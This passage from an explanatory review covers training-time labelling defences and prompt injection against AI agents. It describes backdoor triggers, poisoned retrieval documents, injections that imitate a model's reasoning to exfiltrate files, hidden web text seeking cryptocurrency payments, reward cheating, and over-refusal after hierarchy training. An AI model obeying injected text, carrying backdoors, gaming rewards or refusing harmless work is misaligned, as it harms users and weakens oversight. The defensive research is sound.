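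The effect was small, and the data was artificial. The effect weakened as the batches grew and effectively vanished when one batch held the whole dataset, though by then the model was doing worse on everything. The unreliable tag didn't stop the model from learning. In the first round, definitions with that tag still made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definition. When the researchers asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

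They also skipped the first round and used ordinary words as tags, putting "is" or "is not" in the definitions. The model took on the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when asked who a name referred to, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. Even a plain "not" therefore does not reliably stop a model learning an association.

Tags can have an effect in pre-training too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in which a fixed string in front of useful training documents helped the model answer questions about them. Naming famous institutions made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' documents, probably because an institution's name is a much weaker clue than Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags, which indicated perfectly which definitions would help with other examples. When Krasheninnikov and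 colleagues made the tags less reliable, the tags had less influence.

### Naming the unwanted trait

The instruction to pretend resembles a method called inoculation prompting. A developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait the model should not learn, then omits it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally picks up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals.

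The size of the updates probably explains this. Training pushes up the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary maths question, the push is 0.98. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 0.95, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so their probability stays low and the model still learns to use them.

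Tan and colleagues propose essentially this mechanism, and their tests support it. Instructions that didn't describe the trait had no such effect, even when they were worded much like one that worked. The researchers also taught a model an invented association, that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that depended on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

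The method can also stop a backdoor. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the user's request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. The trigger then made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An instruction describing an assistant that turns evil when the user's message contains "an unusual token" largely prevented this, although it named neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples. An instruction that mentioned evil but no trigger was much less effective. A developer therefore has to guess that the backdoor exists and roughly what triggers it. "An unusual token" would be a poor description of the trigger in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which was an ordinary request for a poem.

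Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, describes a similar result. They trained a model on playful, brief answers, with an instruction to be brief. The model kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. The method has also worked in commercial training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), by Riché, Tan and colleagues, cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that, after learning to cheat for rewards, models developed 75 to 90 per cent less general misbehaviour when the method was used.

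The model still has the unwanted trait, however. Tan and colleagues still got malicious answers with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. Riché and colleagues found that prompts could revive a trait if they shared keywords with the inoculation instruction, copied its structure, or even negated it. The developer has in effect planted a backdoor with a trigger that is hard to define. The method also only works reliably if the model can show the trait on request, which rules out traits it refuses to show and abilities it doesn't yet have.

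### A token for quarantine

A tag with no everyday meaning might be harder to set off by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of generated documents to teach it that the new token marks a quarantine, a setting in which AI systems may misbehave for research. They then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous advice on medicine, money and extreme sports. Each conversation had a system prompt that placed the assistant in quarantine.

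Without the token in its prompt, the finished model gave dangerous advice in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning and system prompts but had not learned what the quarantine meant. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. The finished model still picked up harmless features of the marked conversations, such as writing in German.

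However, a system prompt that described the model as an assistant in quarantine mode, in ordinary English and without the special token, undid this and raised the rate of dangerous advice to 51 per cent. With "sandbox" in place of "quarantine", the rate was 38 per cent. Training on more quarantine documents didn't help either. With 1.8 billion tokens of them, the rate was 38 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a fresh model trained on 300 million.

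O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learned the misbehaviour in those documents better than the restriction on it. They cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models have trouble learning negated and conditional statements from ordinary training text. That difficulty would also help explain why Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers had so little effect.

The quarantine worked poorly on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing dangerous advice and did about equally well on the broader tests. The token did better in one experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers. When the only reward was for dangerous advice, the best quarantine training kept misbehaviour low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

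### Masking tokens out of the loss

Even with tags or inoculation prompts, training still raises the probability of the unwanted text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object to control tokens, which mark training text as desirable or undesirable, because the model still learns to produce the undesirable text, and an attacker who can manipulate the tokens may be able to elicit it. Loss masking avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model to predict the masked tokens.

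In this example, a developer masks the brand name in the sentence "The Larkfield kettle boils fastest", and each word is one token. The probabilities below are made up, and each loss term is again the negative logarithm of a probability.

| Token | Text the model predicts it from | Probability | Loss term | Loss term with "Larkfield" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | start of the text | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
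| Larkfield | The | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0 |
| kettle | The Larkfield | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| boils | The Larkfield kettle | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| fastest | The Larkfield kettle boils | 0.02 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The program runs the model over all five tokens, including the masked one, and then adds up the loss terms. The sum is 20.0 without the mask and 10.8 with it. The update follows the gradient of that sum as usual, but no term in the masked sum rewards the model for writing "Larkfield" after "The".

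But the model still predicts the last three words from text that includes "Larkfield". The update therefore makes "fastest" more probable after "The Larkfield kettle boils", partly by changing how the model processes the brand name. After training on many such sentences, the model would seldom mention Larkfield unprompted but might well call it the fastest if asked. Masking "fastest" instead would remove the loss term that teaches the claim. If the developer masked all five tokens, the loss and gradient would be zero, and the sentence would have no more effect than if the developer had deleted it.

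Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small open model, on facts about fictional authors. When they masked the fictional authors' names, the model wrote a name in 4.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 34.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It still got 20.8 per cent of the answers fully right, compared with 28.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5 per cent without fine-tuning. They also trained the model on a set of Reddit posts with the toxic and possibly toxic sentences masked. It then recognised toxicity better, and produced less of it, than a model trained on the same posts without masks.

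The original OLMo 1B copied names from the questions, and 57.5 per cent of its answers included one. The masked model used names less often. Masking does not penalise the model for using a token, so something else must have caused this drop. Perhaps the unmasked parts of the training answers taught the model to use "he" and "she" instead. In a variant that does penalise the masked tokens, 1.5 per cent of answers included a name.

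Whether masking stops a backdoor depends on which tokens the developer masks. If a poisoned document pairs an odd word with gibberish, the developer has to mask the gibberish. Masking only the odd word does almost nothing, because the model still learns to write gibberish after it. Developers who fine-tune a model on conversations commonly mask the user's messages, where a trigger is likely to be, but this gives little protection against a poisoned reply.

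Masked text can also affect a model in ways a developer doesn't expect. *Surprise Masking* (2026) proposes using a model's own probabilities to filter private data, but concedes that the lower risk in its experiments doesn't formally guarantee privacy, because the masked tokens remain visible as context. Slocum and colleagues made use of this visibility by putting a short masked tag at the start of every false document, so the model learned to write about the claim when it saw the tag, without learning to produce the tag. The model then brought up the claim less often in unrelated conversations, but still treated it as true.

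### Parameters the developer can remove

A developer can also let the model learn from a text but control which parameters change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking the gradient instead of the loss. The developer chooses which parameters each piece of data may update, and can confine the updates from flagged documents to one region of the network. Deleting that region after training removes much of what the model learned from those documents. Cloud and colleagues found that an ability could collect in the chosen region even when they had flagged only some of the relevant data, which is useful because a developer will rarely find all of it.

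Riché and colleagues use adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a model. They train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach a second adapter for the main training. During the main training, the model computes with its original parameters and both adapters, but the updates change only the second adapter. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the original parameters and the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, the main training does little to build it into the second. The method uses the same principle as inoculation prompting, but supplies the trait through parameters instead of an instruction.

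An adapter can supply a trait that no prompt will bring out. In one experiment, the training data was French text written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapter method, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. The adapters also left fewer and weaker accidental backdoors than inoculation prompting did.

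Across nine experiments, the simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. The margins of error were wide, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain. The method also needs training examples of the unwanted trait, which a developer won't have if the poison is unknown.

### Who applies the mark

The most reliable labels are those the training program enforces. If the program sets the loss on a document to zero, it stays zero whatever the document contains, and a parameter the program has frozen doesn't change. A tag the model is trained with only changes how much the model learns or when what it learned affects its output, and a plain warning often does neither.

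An attacker can also forge a text mark. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, when the reliable tag was correct 95 per cent of the time, the model learned false definitions with that tag more readily than true definitions with the unreliable one. A poisoner who could copy such a tag could make a model learn false text more readily. Developers could strip copies of the tag from the pages they collect and add the real one themselves, but they would need some other way to tell which pages are reliable.

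Loss masks and gradient masks also require a developer to know which tokens are poisoned. The filters that missed Draganov and colleagues' poison could not have identified the tokens to mask. Masking text by its source may work better. For example, a developer could mask the public comments on web pages, which Graf and colleagues identified as a route for poisoning, and still train on the articles above them. The model would then not learn to write like the comments. It could still learn from them if unmasked text followed, so it would be safest to put the comments last or leave them out.

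## How retrieved text comes to be obeyed

Masking the comments on a web page during training keeps a model from learning to write like them, but the model may still encounter those comments later, when a user asks it to read the page. The main danger then is that it carries out a request a stranger left in them.

### From the page to the action

When a user asks an assistant to compare kettles, the software around the model puts the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the user's question into one sequence, each behind a role tag, and runs the model on it. The model produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its input, here the address of a kettle shop. The software fetches the page, adds its text to the end of the sequence behind a tool tag, and runs the model again. The model may now answer the user or produce another tool call, which the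 software also carries out. Nothing in a call shows which part of the sequence prompted it, so a call to the email tool looks the same whether the request came from the user or from the page.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that a stack of layers updates in turn. Information passes between tokens through an operation called attention. For the token at position i, a layer computes a score s(i, j) for every token j up to and including that position, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

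a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The layer then updates the vector at position i with an average of information from all those tokens, weighted by a(i, j). The score depends on the two tokens' vectors and has no separate term for who wrote token j, just as the training update had none for who wrote the page. If a token on the kettle page scores one point higher than a token in the developer's instructions, it gets about 2.7 times the weight.

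Without this mixing, the assistant couldn't match the wattages on the page to the user's question. The tool tag comes before the page's text, so attention can still carry information from the tag into the vectors of the tokens that follow, and later layers can use that information to keep the assistant from following a command on the page. But they do so only to the extent that training has shaped them to, and the command's wording also affects the same vectors.

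The failure can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated email assistant built on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. The developer instructed the model to summarise the emails and never to act on requests in them. When a friendly email about a team-building event asked the reader to reply with a confirmation, the model called the email tool to send one.

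### A test of separation

Zverev and colleagues set out to measure instruction–data separation, a model's ability to act on text given as an instruction and only process text given as data. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take an instruction s, some data d and a further small request x. An ideal model carries out x when it is among the instructions and only processes it when it is in the data, so the outputs in the two cases should differ a lot. The separation score is the average difference over many combinations:

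sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how far apart two probability distributions over outputs are. A model that simply joined its two inputs would give the same outputs in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, because it has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore wrote requests with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear unless the model carries out the request. In one item, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral, and the text describes a product launch that left customers indifferent. The extra request is for the name for a group of crows, which is "murder". They ran each model once with the crow question added to the instruction and once with it added to the text. When the question was in the text, GPT-4 classified the text as negative and then answered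 "murder", so it had carried out a request in the data. GPT-3.5 wrote only "neutral". That classification is doubtful, but the model still passes the item if it answered "murder" when the question was in the instruction.

The practical score is a fraction:

separation = (items where the word appears only when the request is among the instructions) / (all items where the word appears when the request is among the instructions)

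Leaving out the other items means that a model gets no credit for ignoring a request it can't carry out. It also fixes a flaw in the theoretical definition, which would give a high score to a model that obeyed only the data and never the instructions. A second measure, utility, is the share of all items in which the word appears when the request is among the instructions. On the test's 9,160 items, GPT-4's utility was 83.3 per cent, or about 7,600 items, and its separation was 20.8 per cent. So in about 6,000 of those 7,600 items, GPT-4 also carried out the request when the request was in the data.

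The table shows the results in per cent for six of the nine models, and the average for the seven open models. "Best prompt" means the wording that worked best for that model in trials on other data.

| Model | Separation, plain | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, plain | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | not tested |
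| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | not tested | 79.2 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 50.0 |

The plain scores probably make the models look worse than they were, because Zverev and colleagues put the instruction in the system message and the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. The scores with the best prompt are fairer. Even with a prompt that told it never to treat the data as instructions, GPT-4 carried out roughly 400 requests in the data. It may also have had an advantage, since Zverev and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write much of the test.

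Fine-tuning raised every open model's separation score above 93 per cent, but Llama-2's utility fell from 83.3 to 16.5 per cent, so it no longer carried out most of the requests even when they were among its instructions. More capable models were not better at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 without a special prompt, and Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models carry out both tasks because they are better at doing two at once.

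These models are all old now, but researchers still use the test. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a model design meant to keep instructions and data apart, uses the same 9,160 items.

### Role confusion

A model that carries out a request in the data may have failed to identify the text as data, or may have identified it correctly and complied anyway. The separation test can't distinguish these cases because it looks only at outputs. Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activity using what they call role probes, simple classifiers of the kind that Slocum and colleagues used to detect implanted beliefs. A role probe takes the vector for one token and estimates the probability that the token belongs to each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own chain of thought (the working it writes before it answers).

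To train their role probes, Ye and colleagues took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each passage in each of the five tags in turn. Because the words were identical, a probe could tell the copies apart only by the tag's effect on the model's vectors. In real conversations, the text behind a user tag nearly always sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and appear to have learned the tag.

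The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning registered as 85 per cent chain of thought, compared with 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the assistant's. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still registered as 83 per cent chain of thought. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning registered as 85 per cent chain of thought and only 2 per cent user text. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, so the style of the text must push the model's vectors in much the same direction as a tag does, and more strongly.

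To test the case relevant to retrieved pages, Ye and colleagues then put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four models, the messages still registered as 76 to 88 per cent user, and never as more than 20 per cent tool. If the tags determined the role, the user figure should have been close to 0 per cent. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the confusion affects what a model does by giving an agent web pages to summarise. Each page contained the same request to send a private file to an outside server, but the surrounding text varied, which changed how strongly the request registered as coming from the user. They measured this before the model had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, grouped by this measurement, the agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest, with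 an almost steady rise between them.

This is a correlation, and the surrounding text might have made the agent more compliant in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the measurement still predicted success among attempts that claimed the same source for the request. A separate experiment on harmful requests in chat is better evidence of cause. Text in the style of a model's own reasoning got models to comply in 61 per cent of cases. When another model reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the style, compliance fell to 10 per cent. The text registered as 79 per cent chain of thought before the rewording and 29 per cent after.

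Other researchers had noticed that system messages become less effective as they get longer, and the probes also suggest why. The later a token came in the sequence, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference.

The evidence does not fully support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's vectors. They used the probes on only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep roles apart better. The probes are also linear, so they can detect only differences that show up in a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. A probe trained on conversations with deliberately mismatched tags might still recover the true tag. The information could be present in the model even if the layers that choose the next action make little use of it. If so, developers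 might be able to fix the problem by training the model to use that information.

### Recognising an attack without recognising its source

A model can score well on injection tests despite this confusion. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways of resisting a hostile page. The model may identify the text as tool output and ignore any command in it, whatever the wording, or it may recognise the command as a familiar kind of attack. The second way fails against attacks that the model doesn't recognise.

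Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on the second way. In 100 attempts to make an agent send a private file, ordinary injections succeeded 26 per cent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 per cent of the time against every other model they tested. Injections that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded 56 to 70 per cent of the time against every model. The web page was tool output in both cases, so a model that relied on the source should have resisted both. They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), in which human attackers routinely reached 100 per cent success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

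A model might also assess whether a request serves the user's task. An agent summarising a page has no reason to send a file anywhere, whoever asks. Ye and colleagues would object that a model that hesitates over every upload will also hesitate when its user asks for one. But how often this happens depends on how good the model's judgement is, and a capable model might make few such mistakes. Hostile requests that fit the task are a harder problem. The line on the kettle page is an example, because a user who wants to compare kettles does want a recommendation.

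### Text that a model believes

A retrieved page can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's context. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues showed that an attacker who can add documents to the collection can choose the model's answer to a particular question. In collections of millions of texts, adding five passages that supported a wrong answer was enough to make the model give that answer about 90 per cent of the time.

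Better role tags wouldn't prevent this, because the model used the passages as information, which is what the tool tag is for. A model could get a perfect separation score and still answer wrongly every time, because the test detects only whether the model carries out a request. To resist false passages, a model or the software around it has to judge whether a claim is true or its source is trustworthy, and the tag doesn't record either.

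Slocum and colleagues found that a model gives up a false claim more readily when challenged if the claim is in its context than if it learned the claim in training. But a user who asks a question because they don't know the answer is unlikely to challenge a wrong answer. Believing a retrieved page can also distort a test when the page is right, as when a model looks up the boiling point of water on Everest during an exam.

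Obeying a text is hard to distinguish from believing it when a false claim leads to an action. Suppose the kettle page falsely states that the shop gives prices only to visitors who leave a phone number, and the assistant enters the user's number. The page contains no command to an AI system. The assistant acts on a false belief about how to get the price its user asked for. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss the false claim, yet the user's number is disclosed just as it would be if the assistant had obeyed a command.

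Ye and colleagues also raise the possibility that a page's tone could affect a model even if the model neither obeys an instruction on the page nor accepts a false claim from it. For example, an enthusiastic product page might make the model more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase. They did not test this.

### Injection rates in late 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since trained newer models to resist injection, and they report that attacks succeed less often. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129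 scenarios. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Attacks through retrieved text (indirect injection) still succeed more often than attacks typed into the chat (direct injection). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect. If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The direct and indirect figures come from different tests, which may not be equally hard, but an agent that reads web pages mainly faces indirect attacks.

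The rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that, in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

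These figures also show that attempts don't all have the same, independent chance of success. If each had a separate 17.8 per cent chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 per cent, but 200 attempts got no further. This suggests that the model was easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others. A single average is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a particular product.

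Developers report their tests differently, which makes companies hard to compare. A VentureBeat comparison from May 2026 found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, some measured after repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Ye and colleagues distrust scores on known attacks most, because a model can score well by recognising those attacks.

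Outside testers still break the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but its test does check for concrete harm such as stolen data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser assistant Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days.

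Attackers on the open web also want more than recommendations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Most such text probably fails, since Khodayari and colleagues measured low compliance with the injections they found online. But the wording of those injections was fixed, whereas a determined attacker can test different wordings on a model until one works.

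The low rates could mean either that newer models have overcome role confusion or that they have learned to recognise more attacks. Role probes could help show which, but they need access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the probes themselves.

An attack that fails in all of n independent trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 129 scenarios, counted as one trial each, that is 2.3 per cent. For 6,000 failed attempts on an AI assistant, a case Willison (2026) discusses, it is 0.05 per cent. The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, and an attacker has every reason to look for one that doesn't. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, accepts that the developers' training has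 made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model anywhere that a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That leaves developers to limit what the agent can do by means outside the model.

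## Can a boundary be built into the model?

Limits imposed from outside the model make an assistant less useful. Blocking it from sending email, for example, prevents leaks by email but also stops it from answering the user's mail. Researchers have therefore also tried to make the model itself treat retrieved text as data rather than instructions. Some have changed only the training, while others have altered how the model represents text or attends to it.

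### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to respect that order. Some training examples contained lower-ranking instructions that the model should follow. To make these, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In other examples, lower-ranking instructions conflicted with higher ones, and they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower instruction.

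For web pages, they used a blunter rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction in a search result. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote the injections. The finished model was much better at keeping its system message secret. It was also better at resisting jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), although the training data contained none. But it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

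A model can easily score well on such training by refusing too much, and OpenAI's later work tries to prevent this. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on deliberately simple tasks. A high-ranking message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the answer follows the rule. An attacking model tests lower-ranking messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them, so the attacks become harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improves. Some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and GPT-5-Mini loses the reward if it refuses.

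Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so nearly 12 per cent of those attacks still worked. The model became modestly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also state the hierarchy as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the system message. Then

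Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each level of instructions narrows the set of acceptable answers unless none would remain, in which case the model ignores that level. If the model applied this rule literally, it would follow the kettle page's instruction, because many answers both compare kettles, as the user asked, and recommend the Larkfield, as the page instructs. Under Wallace and colleagues' blanket rule for web text, the model would ignore the page's instruction. A model trained mainly on conflicting instructions may not learn to resist a command that doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

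*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking to five levels and uses a training loss that depends on how severe a violation is. But the model can still apply a ranking only to the labels it receives. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to follow a hierarchy gives text behind a privileged tag more influence, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put a company's words behind the user's tag, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would give those words the user's authority.

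### Reserved markers and defensive tokens

StruQ, a defence from researchers at Berkeley, separates the instruction from the data with reserved markers. Ordinary text doesn't need these markers, so software can delete any copies from a retrieved page before the model runs. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples, half of which contain an injected instruction that the model must ignore to answer correctly. SecAlign, a successor, instead trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer to the user's instruction and lowering that of the answer to the injected one.

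Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, compared both with a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They added five new tokens to the vocabulary and adjusted only their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. These embeddings contain about 20,000 numbers, while the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. A developer puts the five tokens before the input when security matters and omits them otherwise. The optimised vectors are more than a hundred times as large as those of ordinary tokens, so a prompt written in words is unlikely to have the same effect.

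The table gives averages over four open models, in per cent. The fixed attack injects a prepared instruction to print a particular word. In the optimised attack, a program with full access to the model and its defence searches for text that makes the same injection work. The agent test counts harmful tool calls. Answer quality is the share of answers that a judge model rated above those of a version of GPT-4.

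| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Optimised attack succeeds | Agent attack succeeds | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 95.2 | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Written reminder to ignore commands in the data | 58.5 | 97.9 | 33.3 | 27.4 |
| Defensive tokens | 1.7 | 48.8 | 5.2 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, all parameters trained | 0 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, adapter only | 0.6 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 28.7 |

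Training nearly eliminated the fixed attack with little loss of quality, whereas the written reminder did little and worsened results on the agent test. None of the defences held against the optimised attack. The averages also hide large differences between models. With SecAlign, the optimised attack succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Llama 3.1 and 81.7 per cent against Falcon3, so a developer can't assume that a defence that protects one model will protect another.

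An attacker needs the model's parameters to run this search directly, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Still, the gap between the two attacks suggests that the tested models relied partly on recognising familiar injections, as Ye and colleagues suspect current models generally do.

### Separate embeddings for data

With StruQ, SecAlign and defensive tokens, a word enters the model as the same vector whether it comes from the developer or from a web page, so the model has to infer the source from the markers around it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev and a different group of colleagues changed the vector itself. The software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model turns each successive pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) in a data token's embedding into (−x₂, x₁). This rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so the whole vector keeps its length but is at right angles to the original.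 The rotation applies to everything the software has labelled as data, so nothing an attacker writes on a page can prevent it.

The team fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none containing injections. For comparison, they gave the same training to unmodified models, with special markers and a written explanation of which part was data. On Zverev and colleagues' separation test, rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points. Qwen3 8B's score, for example, rose from 45.3 to 71.4 per cent.

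Injections also succeeded less often, though the size of the drop depended on the model. On one standard set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. The rate fell from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On another set, with injections in emails, web pages and tables, the average fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent. None of these tests included attackers who adapted their wording to the model.

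*ASIDE* also helps show whether models fail to identify the source of a text or identify it and obey anyway, which the role probes left open. In a rotated model, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer, even when the data consisted of instructions. The rotation also affected behaviour, since the model carried out the injection almost twice as often when the researchers gave the injected words their unrotated embeddings. Yet the rotated models still obeyed many injections, so they did not always act on the information about source that was available inside them.

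The unmodified models also separated the two kinds of token reliably after several layers. This is evidence against Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary is absent from a model's vectors, at least for models fine-tuned with clear markers. Training models to act on a source label may therefore be more useful than making the label more conspicuous.

### Source labels inside attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the attention score the term it ordinarily lacks, one for the source of the text. Their software gives every token one of four labels, for the system, the model's own output, the user or other trusted text, and untrusted text. The attention score becomes

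s(i, j) + b(label of i, label of j)

where b is a number that training adjusts, shared by all layers. It starts at zero for most pairs of labels. When a token from the user or the model attends to an untrusted token, b starts as a large negative number. If b were −10, the untrusted token would get about one 22,000th of the weight that an equally relevant trusted token gets.

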